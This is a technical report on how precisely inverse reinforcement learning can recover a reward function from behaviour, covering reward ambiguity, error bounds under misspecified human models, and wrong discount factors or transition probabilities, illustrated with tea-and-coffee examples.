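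The ordering of policies determines the relative spacing of the rewards. Under (3, 2, 0), always drinking coffee is as good as drinking tea two thirds of the time and water one third. Any reward function with the same ordering must keep that tie, so coffee's reward must be two thirds of the way up from water's to tea's, as it is in (4, 3, 1) and (6, 4, 0). In (3, 1, 0) it is one third of the way up, so the ordering is different.

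Once one reward has been scaled and shifted so that the two functions J are identical, counting dimensions shows how the rewards can still differ. With |S| states and |A| actions, R̄ consists of |S||A| numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, and the region of visit counts has the same number of dimensions. Because the counts have a fixed positive total, J determines one more combination of rewards, which makes |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 in all. R̄ can therefore change in |S| − 1 independent directions without affecting J. A potential function has |S| numbers, and requiring the average starting potential to be zero, so that J does not shift, leaves |S| − 1 free. Shaping therefore accounts for every change in R̄ that leaves J the same. The rewards can otherwise differ only by redistribution, which changes how each average is divided among the next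 states.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a rational person's preferences between lotteries determine the utility of each prize, up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. A policy is a kind of lottery over trajectories, but the environment limits which lotteries policies can produce. If an action always leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, preferences between policies can't determine how the reward is divided between those outcomes. Skalse and colleagues found that knowing the preferences over all lotteries between possible trajectories, including lotteries no policy could produce, would remove this freedom to redistribute reward.

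### What noisy behaviour leaves undetermined

A behavioural model groups two reward functions together if it maps them to the same policy, and this grouping is called the model's ambiguity. With unlimited data and a correct model, a learner can identify the group that contains the true reward but cannot tell which member it is. This does no harm if every member of the group would serve the learner's purpose equally well.

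Anything computed from an object also inherits that object's ambiguity. If two rewards have the same Q*, they share everything that depends on the reward only through Q*. Redistribution never changes Q*, and a Boltzmann-rational policy is a function of Q*, so no amount of Boltzmann-rational behaviour can show how a reward is divided among next states. Skalse and colleagues can therefore rule out a data source as soon as an intermediate step loses the necessary information.

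To find the exact ambiguity of the Boltzmann-rational model, they start from the equation for Q*, rearranged to isolate the reward:

E[ R(s, a, S′) ] = Q*(s, a) − γ E[ max_a′ Q*(S′, a′) ]

Knowing Q* is therefore equivalent to knowing every average reward, which determines R up to redistribution. The policy determines slightly less than Q* does, because the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same Φ(s), so it leaves these differences unchanged. Conversely, if two rewards give the same differences, their Q* functions differ by an amount that depends only on the state. Shaping one reward by that amount makes the Q* functions equal, so any remaining difference between the rewards is redistribution. Boltzmann-rational behaviour thus determines the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution.

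Scaling is not part of the ambiguity, because a learner that knows β can work out the exact gaps in value.

The MCE model has the same ambiguity. The argument is nearly identical, with the soft Q-function in place of Q*, even though the two models usually predict different policies for the same reward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, had already solved the MCE case for rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Given a policy π that takes every action with positive probability, one can pick any function v of states and set

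R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(S′) ]

Each choice of v yields exactly one reward that produces π, and v is then the value the agent attaches to each state, including the value it places on acting randomly. For a person who drinks tea 88% of the time and coffee otherwise, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, choosing v = 0 gives rewards of about −0.06 for tea and −1.06 for coffee. Choosing v = 10.6 gives about 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, which leaves the gap between them at 1.

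The formula in effect applies potential shaping with Φ = −v. Redistribution plays no role because these rewards do not depend on the next state. Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. The reward has |S||A| numbers and the policy gives |S|(|A| − 1) constraints on them, so one number per state stays free. This is why econometricians get a unique answer when they follow their usual practice of fixing the reward of one reference action in each state, whether or not the fixed value is correct. Rawat and Rust mention a newer alternative by van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who assume that some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state.

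Other researchers had studied parts of this problem. Ng, Harada and Russell had shown that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies, but Cao and colleagues observe that, in one fixed environment, rewards that lead to the same policy can differ by more than shaping. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) studied particular classes of tasks. Skalse and colleagues allowed arbitrary random transitions and rewards that depend on the next state, and added the Boltzmann-rational model.

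### What optimal behaviour leaves undetermined

An agent that always acts optimally, and sometimes takes each action that ties for best, reveals which actions are optimal in each state. Skalse and colleagues proved that it reveals nothing more, so the reward is determined only up to optimality-preserving transformations. The learner can therefore recover the optimal policies but generally not the policy ordering. With three drinks, only seven sets of drinks could be optimal, but coffee's reward could lie anywhere between those of water and tea, and each position gives a different policy ordering.

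Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that this loss occurs in every environment except those with one state and two actions, such as the choice between tea and coffee. In other environments, some observations still determine the whole ordering, for example when a person treats tea and coffee as equally good and never drinks water. But two rewards with the same optimal policies can order the other policies very differently, and Skalse and Abate expect the worst such disagreement to be large in most environments.

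Even this result depends on the agent taking every optimal action. A reward of zero everywhere, which would otherwise fit any behaviour, then fits only an agent that takes every action in every state. Skalse and Abate proved that under any other rule for breaking ties, the learner can't be certain of the optimal policies either. The condition is a strong one for people, since someone with two equally good routes to work may well only ever use one.

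The learner can lose more information about the reward if it sees trajectories rather than the policy itself. Boltzmann-rational and MCE agents occasionally try every action, so given enough time they show what they would do in every reachable state. But an optimal driver never visits streets off the best routes. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards on those streets can then vary greatly, as long as no detour becomes worth taking.

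### When the ambiguity does no harm

Under the two noisy models, Boltzmann-rational and MCE, a person's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution, which both preserve the policy ordering. Skalse and Abate conclude that if the person follows one of these models, and the learner uses the same model with the right parameters, then every reward that fits the person's policy ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the learner observed the behaviour. Ng and Russell's original worry, that too many rewards explain the same behaviour, therefore doesn't matter for choosing between policies in that environment.

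The student who values passing the exam and the student who enjoys studying but hates to waste the effort have equivalent rewards in the table above. They would behave identically under either noisy model, so a psychologist who wanted to know how each student feels about each step couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour.

The noisy models identify the reward slightly more precisely than is needed for choosing policies. They distinguish a reward from its double, even though both rank policies in the same order. A wrong model that distorts only the scale of the reward is therefore harmless for choosing policies.

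## Bounding the reward error by the error in the model (December 2022 onward)

When rewards are sorted into classes, a learnt reward is either in the right class or not. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked instead whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. They reasoned that if tiny errors in the model could ruin the inference, reward learning would be a poor basis for making machines do what people want. Their paper appeared in December 2022, the same month as Skalse and Abate's first paper on misspecification. Skalse and Abate wanted conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, while Hong and colleagues looked for sufficient ones, under which a better model guarantees a smaller upper bound on the reward error.

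### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by a list of numbers θ, such as the weights on known features or the position of a goal. The learner sees n pairs of states and actions and picks the parameters under which its model f makes them most likely:

θ_H = the θ that maximises (1/n) Σ log f_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

This is looser than the equation f(R_H) = g(R*), because the learner no longer has to reproduce the observed behaviour exactly. A learner with few parameters usually can't do that when there are many states.

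The reward error is the squared Euclidean distance ‖θ_H − θ*‖², the sum of the squared differences between the learnt and the true parameters. For the model error they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's true action probabilities and the predicted ones:

KL(g ‖ f) = Σ_a g(a | s) log( g(a | s) / f(a | s) )

The divergence is zero when the two agree, and it grows without limit as the probability f gives to something the agent does approaches zero. The tea drinker from earlier picks tea 88% of the time, and a learner that assumes β = 1 would predict 73% from the true reward, so the divergence is about 0.067.

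Hong and colleagues use two versions of this measure. The worst-case divergence is the largest value over all states and all possible rewards. The weighted divergence is the average over the states the agent visits, using only the true reward. They use the worst-case version for their negative result, because a failure is more worrying if it can happen even when the models are close everywhere. They use the weighted version for their positive result, because it is never larger and so gives a tighter bound.

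### A tiny bias that misleads the learner

The negative result concerns agents that choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any dataset and any ε > 0, Hong and colleagues construct an agent whose worst-case divergence from the model is below ε, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. Each action in the dataset is the agent's most likely action in that state, so the result does not depend on the dataset containing unlikely actions.

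The construction starts with the parameters θ_H that the learner would infer from the dataset and chooses true parameters θ* as far from them as possible. The agent's behaviour g is identical to f for every reward except θ*. At θ*, g has a higher probability density in a tiny interval around each observed action, equal to the highest density that occurs anywhere in the model. The n intervals, each of width δ, cover a total length of at most nδ, so shrinking δ makes the divergence as small as desired. The learner still uses f, so it infers θ_H. Hong and colleagues state that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two parameter lists. The construction guarantees only a quarter, since θ_H may lie in the middle of the range, but the error is still very large.

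In their example, an agent picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives the reward a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ). Low numbers give higher rewards when θ is near 0, and high numbers do when θ is near 1. The agent is Boltzmann-rational, except that when θ is below 0.001 it is a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval near 1 than a Boltzmann-rational agent would be. The learner then infers from a single choice in that interval that θ is about 1, when it is actually about 0.

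Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions that happen to be in the dataset. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the divergence is about 0.01, and the agent picks a number inside it only about once in 1,700 choices. In a large sample these choices would hardly matter, and the learner would infer a θ near 0. The construction therefore depends on a small, unrepresentative dataset, whereas Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that small errors in the model can mislead even a learner that is given the whole policy.

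### The bound under strong log-concavity

For the positive result, Hong and colleagues assume that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at least as sharply as some parabola. Formally, there is a constant c > 0 such that for all states, actions and parameters θ and θ′

log f_θ′(a | s) ≤ log f_θ(a | s) + ∇_θ log f_θ(a | s) · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2) ‖θ′ − θ‖²

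They call this strong log-concavity and assume it for both f and g. Their theorem then states that

E_D∼g [ ‖θ_H − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) E_s∼w* [ KL( g_θ*(· | s) ‖ f_θ*(· | s) ) ]

The left side averages over datasets D that the agent could produce, and w* is the discounted share of time the agent spends in each state. The right side is the weighted divergence multiplied by 2/c.

With unlimited data, the learner scores each θ by its average log-likelihood, and the score peaks at θ_H. The true parameters θ* score below the peak by at most the divergence between g and f at θ*. If that divergence is small and the peak is sharply curved, θ* must be close to θ_H, because only parameters near θ_H score almost as well.

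This argument uses only the curvature of f. That helps a user of the theorem, who can inspect f, the assumed model, but not g, the agent's true model. The published proof also relies on the curvature of g, and its last step treats a term that can be negative as a KL divergence, but the bound still holds with enough data. With little data, the inequality cannot limit the estimate's distance from the agent's real reward, because chance moves the estimate even when f is perfect and the right side is zero. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by defining θ* as the parameters that fit the dataset best under g.

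Because the left side is a squared distance, reducing the model's divergence by a factor of 100 lowers the limit on the distance by a factor of ten. Hong and colleagues conclude that refining the model will "monotonically improve" the learnt reward. The theorem is slightly weaker than that, because the error can rise for a time even as its upper limit falls.

### Why near-certain choices weaken the bound

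Take two actions, tea and coffee, and a learner that assumes β = 1. The only parameter is the reward gap between them. If the learner observes tea with probability p, it infers a gap of log(p / (1 − p)). The log-probability of either drink has curvature p(1 − p), which is therefore the value of c at that point:

| Probability of tea | Inferred reward gap | c = p(1 − p) | 2/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 8 |
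| 0.88 | 2.0 | 0.105 | 19 |
| 0.990 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 202 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.0010 | 2,002 |

Moving the observed probability from 0.50 to 0.51 shifts the inferred gap by 0.04, while moving it from 0.990 to 0.999, a slightly smaller change, shifts the gap by 2.3. The divergence is about 34 times as large for the second change as for the first, but the squared error in the reward is over 3,000 times as large. When someone nearly always makes the same choice, their behaviour hardly depends on how strong the preference is, so a small error in the model can correspond to a large difference in reward.

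The constant c has to hold for every reward the learner considers, so the most extreme one determines it. If the gap can range from −2 to 2, c is 0.105. For the tea drinker with β = 2, the bound is then (2 / 0.105) × 0.067 ≈ 1.3 and the actual squared error is (2 − 1)² = 1, so the theorem is quite informative here. If gaps of up to 10 are possible, c falls to about 0.00005. If the gap has no limit, no positive c works, even for this simple model. Hong and colleagues do assume bounded rewards, but the error bound depends heavily on how large those rewards can be.

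The same effect appears in models trained on people's stated preferences, as Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show. They imagine two models trained on the same data. One gives option A a 99.99% chance of being preferred to C, the other 98.01%, and both give C a 2% chance against B. The standard formula then predicts that people prefer A to B 99.5% of the time according to one model and 50% according to the other. (The paper prints 96% for the first figure, apparently a slip.)

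### Wrong beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two particular biases, in an MCE agent with α = 1. If the agent has a wrong idea of where its actions lead, the weighted divergence is at most

2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities of the next states. If the agent discounts with γ_g and the learner assumes γ_f, it is at most

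2 |A| R_max |γ_f − γ_g| / ((1 − γ_f)(1 − γ_g))

Both limits go to zero as the bias does, as the theory requires, but they are very loose in practice. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, the first limit is 75,000 times Δ, so an error of 0.001 in the transition probabilities allows a divergence of up to 75. By comparison, a model that picks uniformly at random among five actions has a divergence of at most log 5 ≈ 1.6 from any agent.

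### Experiments with simulated agents and ten people

The experiments tested whether natural biases behave as the bound predicts. In each of them the learner had to infer a single number.

| Task | What the learner infers | How the agent departs from the assumed model |
|---|---|---|
| Three 8 by 4 grids | The reward for reaching the goal | It underestimates the chance of slipping, or discounts too heavily |
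| Lunar Lander with continuous controls | The horizontal position of the landing pad | It misjudges the strength of its thrusters, or is still learning |
| Lunar Lander with discrete controls | The horizontal position of the landing pad | It imitates ten people |

In the grids, the agent received a reward of 3 for reaching the goal and 1 for reaching a nearer waypoint. Lava trapped the agent and gave no reward, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. An agent that underestimated this slipping took dangerous routes to the goal, and a short-sighted agent went to the waypoint instead. The learner assumed both agents were noisily optimal and chose among 64 reward values between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues computed the behaviour in the grids exactly, so there was no sampling noise. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, they drew ten datasets of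 10,000 observations each.

For every simulated bias, the reward error rose less than proportionally with the weighted divergence. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. In one grid, a given error about slipping led to a larger reward error than in the other two, but it also changed the agent's behaviour more.

For the last task, Hong and colleagues pooled the games of ten people and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's model mixed a near-optimal policy with the imitation network, and as the network's share of the mixture rose, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell. There was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

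This is encouraging, but the test was an easy one. Mixing in the human policy moves the model straight towards the truth, while a psychologist who improves a model may fix one bias and leave another that used to offset it. With only one unknown number, there is also little room for different rewards to explain the same behaviour. Chan and colleagues had found that treating a short-sighted agent as Boltzmann-rational did serious damage. The two findings are compatible because the bound allows a large reward error when the model error is large.

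*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the paper as evidence that reward inference can be highly brittle, including in continuous control, although the paper's own continuous-control experiments showed the opposite.

### Objections to the distance and the assumptions

Skalse and Abate criticised the approach in 2024, starting with its use of Euclidean distance. Two rewards can be numerically close, such as 0.01 and −0.01 for tea, but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate preferred a STARC distance, which ignores scale and is zero only when both rewards rank policies in the same order.

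Hong and colleagues acknowledged that better measures exist, but avoided measuring performance because a learnt reward may be used in an unknown environment, which could magnify small disagreements. A stronger argument for using the distance ‖θ_H − θ*‖ applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's work. The returns of any policy under the learnt and true rewards then differ by at most this distance times the length of the policy's vector of discounted feature totals. In any environment, a machine that optimises the learnt reward loses at most twice the largest such difference. If the feature vector has length at most 1 at each step and γ = 0.98, the vector of totals has length at most 50, so a distance of 0.01 reduces the return by at most 1.

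This covers the case where the rewards for tea are 0.01 and −0.01, in which the machine does the worst possible thing but little is at stake. A small Euclidean distance therefore limits the absolute loss, while a small STARC distance limits the loss relative to what could be gained. The absolute limit is useful only to someone who knows the scale of the true reward, because a loss of 1 is trivial if the best policy earns 100 but disastrous if it earns 1.

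Skalse and Abate also objected that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real problems. Hong and colleagues had called the assumption strong and set ambiguity aside as a separate matter. Strong log-concavity already rules ambiguity out. Suppose two different parameter lists gave the same policy. Halfway between them, the condition would make every action more probable than it is at either end, so the probabilities would add up to more than 1, which is impossible. For instance, if tea and coffee each have their own reward, adding 1 to both changes no behaviour, so no positive c exists. Fixing coffee's reward at 0 removes this ambiguity.

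The best reply is that one can often restrict the rewards in this way and may benefit from doing so. Skalse and Abate proved that in general no error in the discount factor or the transition function is small enough to be safe. This seems to contradict the limits for these two biases, but their proof relies on pairs of rewards that look alike under one discount factor or transition function and very different under another. They accept that a restricted set of rewards might exclude such pairs, as long as it still contains the true reward.

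Another approach leaves the ambiguity in place and bounds the error only in the part of the reward that can be estimated from behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) does this for MCE agents with rewards that are linear in known features. The method measures how sharply the learner's score curves in each direction of parameter space. Directions with no curvature, such as those that correspond to potential shaping, cannot be estimated, so the method leaves them out and the guarantee covers only the rest.

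Skalse and Abate call strong log-concavity itself opaque and largely unexamined. Hong and colleagues give the intuition that, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But they also show that ordinary planning can break this rule. On a 3 by 3 grid, the value of moving up from the centre is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Its value is 9 both when θ is 1 and when θ is 9, so a strong tendency to move up could indicate either value of θ.

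The condition is also stricter than the argument for the bound requires. As stated, it must hold in every state, so every state would have to provide information about every parameter, but the argument needs enough curvature only on average over the states the agent visits. For an MCE agent with linear rewards, the score used by Villin and colleagues never curves the wrong way, whatever the environment. For other models, a user would have to check this. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

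### Errors that more data cannot remove

A reward estimated from real data can be wrong because the model of the agent is wrong, or because the learner has estimated the behaviour badly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes behavioural from statistical misspecification. Behavioural misspecification means the assumed decision model did not produce the observed policy. Statistical misspecification means the functions the learner fits, such as a particular kind of neural network, cannot represent the policy or the Q-function.

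The paper uses the MCE model and makes the reward unique by fixing a reference value in each state, as econometricians do. It estimates the policy with an ordinary classifier, then computes the reward by a series of regressions. Its guarantees bound the distance between the estimated reward and the reward that the MCE model assigns to the true policy. If the agent is not an MCE agent, the reward assigned by the model still exists but need not be what the agent wants. The theorem of Hong and colleagues concerns the difference between that reward and the agent's actual one, which further observation did not remove in the tea drinker example.

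Near-certain choices also increase the statistical error. The part of the guarantee that comes from estimating the policy grows with 1/√p, where p is a lower limit on the probability of any action. This factor is 1.4 when p is 0.5 and about 32 when p is 0.001.

Villin and colleagues cover both kinds of error with a single bound. They suppose that the agent behaves like an MCE agent with a slightly different reward from the true one, perhaps because it is mistaken about the task. Up to constant factors, the performance lost by using the learnt reward is then at most an estimation error, which shrinks with more demonstrations, plus the agent's own shortfall under the true reward, which does not. If the learner's only mistake is the wrong α, the shortfall is at most a constant times (α_f/α_g − 1)², where α_f is the assumed value and α_g the agent's. The squared term is 0.01 if α_f is off by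 10% and 1 if it is off by 100%.

A wrong α leaves the ranking of policies intact but still lowers performance, because Villin and colleagues count the bonus for randomness as part of performance. A machine that estimates the rewards at twice their true size will act less randomly than it should.

### Inverting the wrong response function

In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) examined how errors grow when an observer infers values from probabilities. Their agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs while learning which is best. The observer tries to infer how much better the agent currently believes one option is than another, which may differ from the true difference.

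In the reference model, the agent chooses option a with probability v((μ_a − κ)/σ_a). μ_a is its current estimate of the payoff, σ_a is its uncertainty, κ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and v is an increasing response function. The observer applies the inverse of v to the probabilities and multiplies the results by the uncertainties, which it can calculate from the past choices. If v is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse multiplies an error in the probability by roughly its slope, which is about 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, 38 at 0.01 and 297 at 0.001.

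Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which both options compared have at least a minimum probability. Their bound on the error is then roughly the largest slope in the permitted range times the mismatch between the agent's true probabilities and those of the reference model, plus any difference in how the two form their estimates. An agent that almost always chooses the same option provides few usable rounds.

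They tested this with four options over 2,000 rounds, repeated 100 times. The observer knew the exact probabilities but used the wrong response function, so all the error came from the wrong model. The error stayed bounded but was not zero. They also tried agents that used other learning algorithms. The error was smallest for Thompson sampling, which closely resembles the reference model, and largest for Maillard sampling, which does not.

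These tests used a minimum probability of 0.4, so they included only rounds in which the agent was almost equally likely to choose either of two options. Petriconi and colleagues also kept only the runs in which the mismatch was less than half that minimum. With eight options and a normal response function, only three of the runs with Maillard sampling qualified. The results show that a moderately wrong response function does limited harm when choices are close to even, which is where we would expect the least harm from the table for tea and coffee.

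## Small mismatches that remove the guarantee (2024)

Skalse and Abate (2024) examined some mistakes that almost every learner makes. The agent's behaviour may differ slightly from the model's predictions, or the learner may assume a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function. They measured the error in the inferred reward by the STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A model f is ε-robust to g if a learner that assumes f always returns a reward within ε of the true one, whether the observed behaviour comes from g or f. For each of these mistakes, Skalse and Abate proved that the guarantee fails at every useful ε, however small the mistake.

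### Behaviour close to the model's predictions

The distance between two policies can be measured as the Euclidean distance between their action probabilities. A model g is a δ-perturbation of f if it differs from f but the policies f(R) and g(R) are at most δ apart for every reward function R. This covers any bias that has only a small effect on behaviour. It also covers sampling error, because a policy estimated from a limited number of observations differs slightly from the actual policy.

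Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to δ-perturbation if it is ε-robust to every δ-perturbation whose policies f can also produce. They prove that this holds exactly when f sends very different rewards to noticeably different policies:

if d(R₁, R₂) > ε, then ‖f(R₁) − f(R₂)‖ > δ

Here d is the distance between rewards. They call a model with this property ε/δ-separating.

To see why separation is enough, suppose that f is separating and g is a δ-perturbation of f. The learner observes g(R*) and returns a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). Since g(R*) is within δ of f(R*), so is f(R_H). Because f is separating, two rewards whose policies are at most δ apart are at most ε apart, so R_H is within ε of R*.

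To see why separation is necessary, suppose that two rewards R₁ and R₂ are more than ε apart but f sends them to policies within δ of each other. Let g agree with f on every other reward and swap these two, so that g(R₁) = f(R₂) and g(R₂) = f(R₁). This g is a δ-perturbation of f. If the true reward is R₂, the learner observes f(R₁) and may return R₁, which is more than ε away. (If f sends both rewards to the same policy, the swap changes nothing, but then the learner can't tell them apart even with the correct model.)

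An agent that swaps its behaviour between just two rewards is contrived, like the agent in Hong and colleagues' negative result, but it misleads even a learner that knows its whole policy.

### Agents with almost no preference

Separation fails for every continuous model, meaning one in which a small enough change in the reward makes only a small change in the policy. Suppose coffee has reward 0. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for tea rank policies in opposite orders, so they are at distance 1. But a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 picks tea 50.25% of the time under the first and 49.75% under the second. Moving both rewards closer to 0 brings the two policies closer together while the distance between the rewards stays at 1, so no positive δ separates the policies for every such pair.

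The same argument works in any environment. If R ranks some policy above another, then cR and −cR have opposite orderings for every positive c. As c shrinks, both rewards approach zero, so a continuous model gives them policies that become arbitrarily close. A continuous model is therefore not ε/δ-separating for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. The Boltzmann-rational and MCE models are both continuous. The optimality model is discontinuous, since it jumps from always coffee to always tea as tea's reward passes zero. But it still gives no guarantee at small ε, because it leaves too much of the policy ordering undetermined.

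For an agent this close to indifference, sampling error alone can reverse the inferred preference. It takes 40,000 mornings for the standard error on tea's frequency to fall to 0.25 percentage points, which is how far the agent is from an even split.

Skalse and Abate don't find this case very worrying by itself, because few agents care so little about everything. One might simply rule out small rewards, for instance by considering only reward functions of one fixed size, where size means the Euclidean length of the list of rewards. They prove that this doesn't help. Consider these two rewards for tea and coffee:

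- tea 10.01, coffee 9.99
- tea 9.99, coffee 10.01

Both lists have the same length, about 14.14, but the gaps between the drinks are only 0.02 and −0.02. The 10 that both drinks share accounts for nearly all the length and has no effect on choices. In general, adding the same large shaping term to a tiny reward and to its negative gives two rewards with opposite policy orderings and nearly the same policy. The two rewards have the same length if the shaping term is at right angles to the tiny reward.

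### Limits on weak and strong preferences

The example suggests a better restriction, on the part of the reward that affects the ranking of policies. Write C(R) for the smallest reward function that potential shaping and next-state redistribution can make from R. For the first reward above, C(R) is 0.01 for tea and −0.01 for coffee. To get the STARC distance between two rewards, Skalse and Abate scale C(R) to length 1 for each of them (if it is zero, it stays zero) and take half the Euclidean distance between the results. Suppose that every reward under consideration satisfies

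a ≤ ‖C(R)‖ ≤ b

for some positive numbers a and b. The Boltzmann-rational model then has a positive δ for every positive ε. This deduction is this report's own, and it has four steps:

1. The Boltzmann-rational policy depends only on C(R), and two different values of C(R) always give different policies, because shaping and redistribution are the only changes that the policy does not reveal.
2. Consider all pairs of permitted C(R) whose STARC distance is at least ε. These pairs form a closed and bounded set in a space with finitely many dimensions, which mathematicians call a compact set.
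3. The distance between the two policies varies continuously over this set and is never zero. A continuous function on a compact set reaches its minimum, so the policies are always at least some positive distance m apart.
4. Any δ smaller than m therefore meets the separation condition, which makes the model ε-robust to δ-perturbation on these rewards.

The same argument works for the MCE model. It doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which requires the set to include every reward of some fixed length. Such a set always contains rewards whose C(R) is almost zero.

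In the tea and coffee example, if β = 1 and one drink is always better by at least 1, the agent picks tea either at least 73.1% of the time or at most 26.9%. The margin is therefore about 46 percentage points, and a smaller shift cannot turn behaviour that fits one preference into behaviour that fits the opposite one. The safe margin is only half as large, because the shifted behaviour may fall between the two permitted ranges. Suppose an agent prefers tea by 1 but, for some reason outside the model, picks it only 43% of the time. No permitted reward fits this behaviour exactly, and a learner that chooses the closest fit would choose 26.9% and infer a preference for coffee. If the shift is less than m/2, the closest fit is also less than m/2 from the observed policy, so the true and learnt rewards predict policies less than m apart, and the guarantee holds.

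The upper limit b matters because very strong preferences also make different rewards hard to tell apart. Rewards of (30, 20, 0) and (30, 10, 0) for tea, coffee and water order policies differently, with a STARC distance of about 0.19. At β = 1 the agent picks tea more than 99.99% of the time under both, and the two policies are less than 0.0001 apart. Compactness shows that a positive δ exists, but if the permitted preferences are this strong, δ may be too small to be useful. Near-certain choices weakened Hong and colleagues' bound for the same reason.

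### A slightly wrong discount factor

In 2022 Skalse and Abate proved that a learner with the wrong discount factor can't be sure of recovering even the optimal policies. In 2024 they found that two similar discount factors need not lead to similar policies, and explained why with a three-state example. In 2022 they had supposed the opposite and left the question for later work.

An agent starts in state s₀. It can go straight to s₂, where nothing more happens, or it can go there through s₁. The direct route earns 1, and the detour earns 0 on each of its two steps. Suppose that the agent discounts with γ = 0.95, while the learner assumes γ = 0.90. The learner may then return the rewards in the third column:

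| Route | True rewards | Learnt rewards | Learnt value at γ = 0.90 | Learnt value at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Detour | 0, then 0 | −36, then 40 | −36 + 0.90 × 40 = 0 | −36 + 0.95 × 40 = 2 |

At γ = 0.90, the learnt rewards give each route exactly the value it has for the agent, so they fit the agent's behaviour perfectly under any of the three standard models. But at the agent's real discount factor, the detour is worth 2, so a machine that used the learnt rewards would take the route the agent likes less. The learnt and true rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, which is the largest error possible. The learner could equally well have returned the true rewards, but the behaviour gives no evidence for them over the learnt ones.

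The learnt rewards come from potential shaping at γ = 0.90, with a potential of −40 at s₁ and 0 elsewhere. Shaping cancels out at the discount factor used to construct it, but at another one some of it remains. If the potential is X in one state and 0 in all others, the return of a policy changes by

X n (γ_f − γ_g) − pX

where γ_f is the learner's discount factor, γ_g is the agent's, n is the discounted number of times that the policy is expected to enter the state, and p is the probability of starting there. (The proof by Skalse and Abate in 2022 prints the last sign as a plus, which doesn't affect their argument.) The term pX is the same for every policy, but the first term favours some policies over others. In the example, n is 1 for the detour, so its value rises by −40 × (0.90 − 0.95) = 2.

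Moving the discount factors closer together doesn't help, because X can be arbitrarily large. If the agent's discount factor were 0.901, rewards of −1,800 and 2,000 for the detour would fit the behaviour and again make the detour worth 2.

Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in every environment where, in at least one state, the choice of action affects which state comes next. The choice between tea and coffee is an exception, because both drinks lead back to the same state, so no one has to weigh a reward now against a reward later. In the environments the result covers, a model that potential shaping doesn't affect, such as any of the three standard ones, can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one when γ is wrong, however close it is to the correct value and whatever discount factor γ′ is used to compare the rewards.

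The figure of 0.5 comes from the following argument. Since γ_f and γ_g differ, at least one of them differs from γ′. Some reward function R† consists only of potential shaping at that discount factor, such as −36 and 40 for the detour and 0 for the direct route. A model with that discount factor gives the same policy for R† and −R†. At γ′, however, R† affects the ranking of policies and −R† reverses that ranking, so the two rewards are at distance 1.

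If γ_f differs from γ′, the learner can't distinguish R† from −R† even when its model is correct, so no guarantee holds for ε below 1. If γ_g differs instead, an agent with reward R† behaves the same way as an agent with reward −R†. The learner may then return the same reward for both agents, and that reward can be within ε of both R† and −R† only if ε is at least 1/2.

A guarantee of 0.5 is very weak, because a reward of zero everywhere, which ranks no policy above any other, is 0.5 away from every reward that does. Skalse and Abate note that researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily, and that published estimates of how people discount vary widely.

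### A slightly wrong transition function

Next-state redistribution causes the same difficulty when the learner's transition probabilities are wrong, because it preserves average rewards only under those probabilities. A learner that assigns equal probability to two outcomes can't distinguish rewards of 100 and −98 from rewards of 1 and 1, since both pairs average 1. If the first outcome's true probability is 0.49, the first pair averages −0.98 and the second still averages 1.

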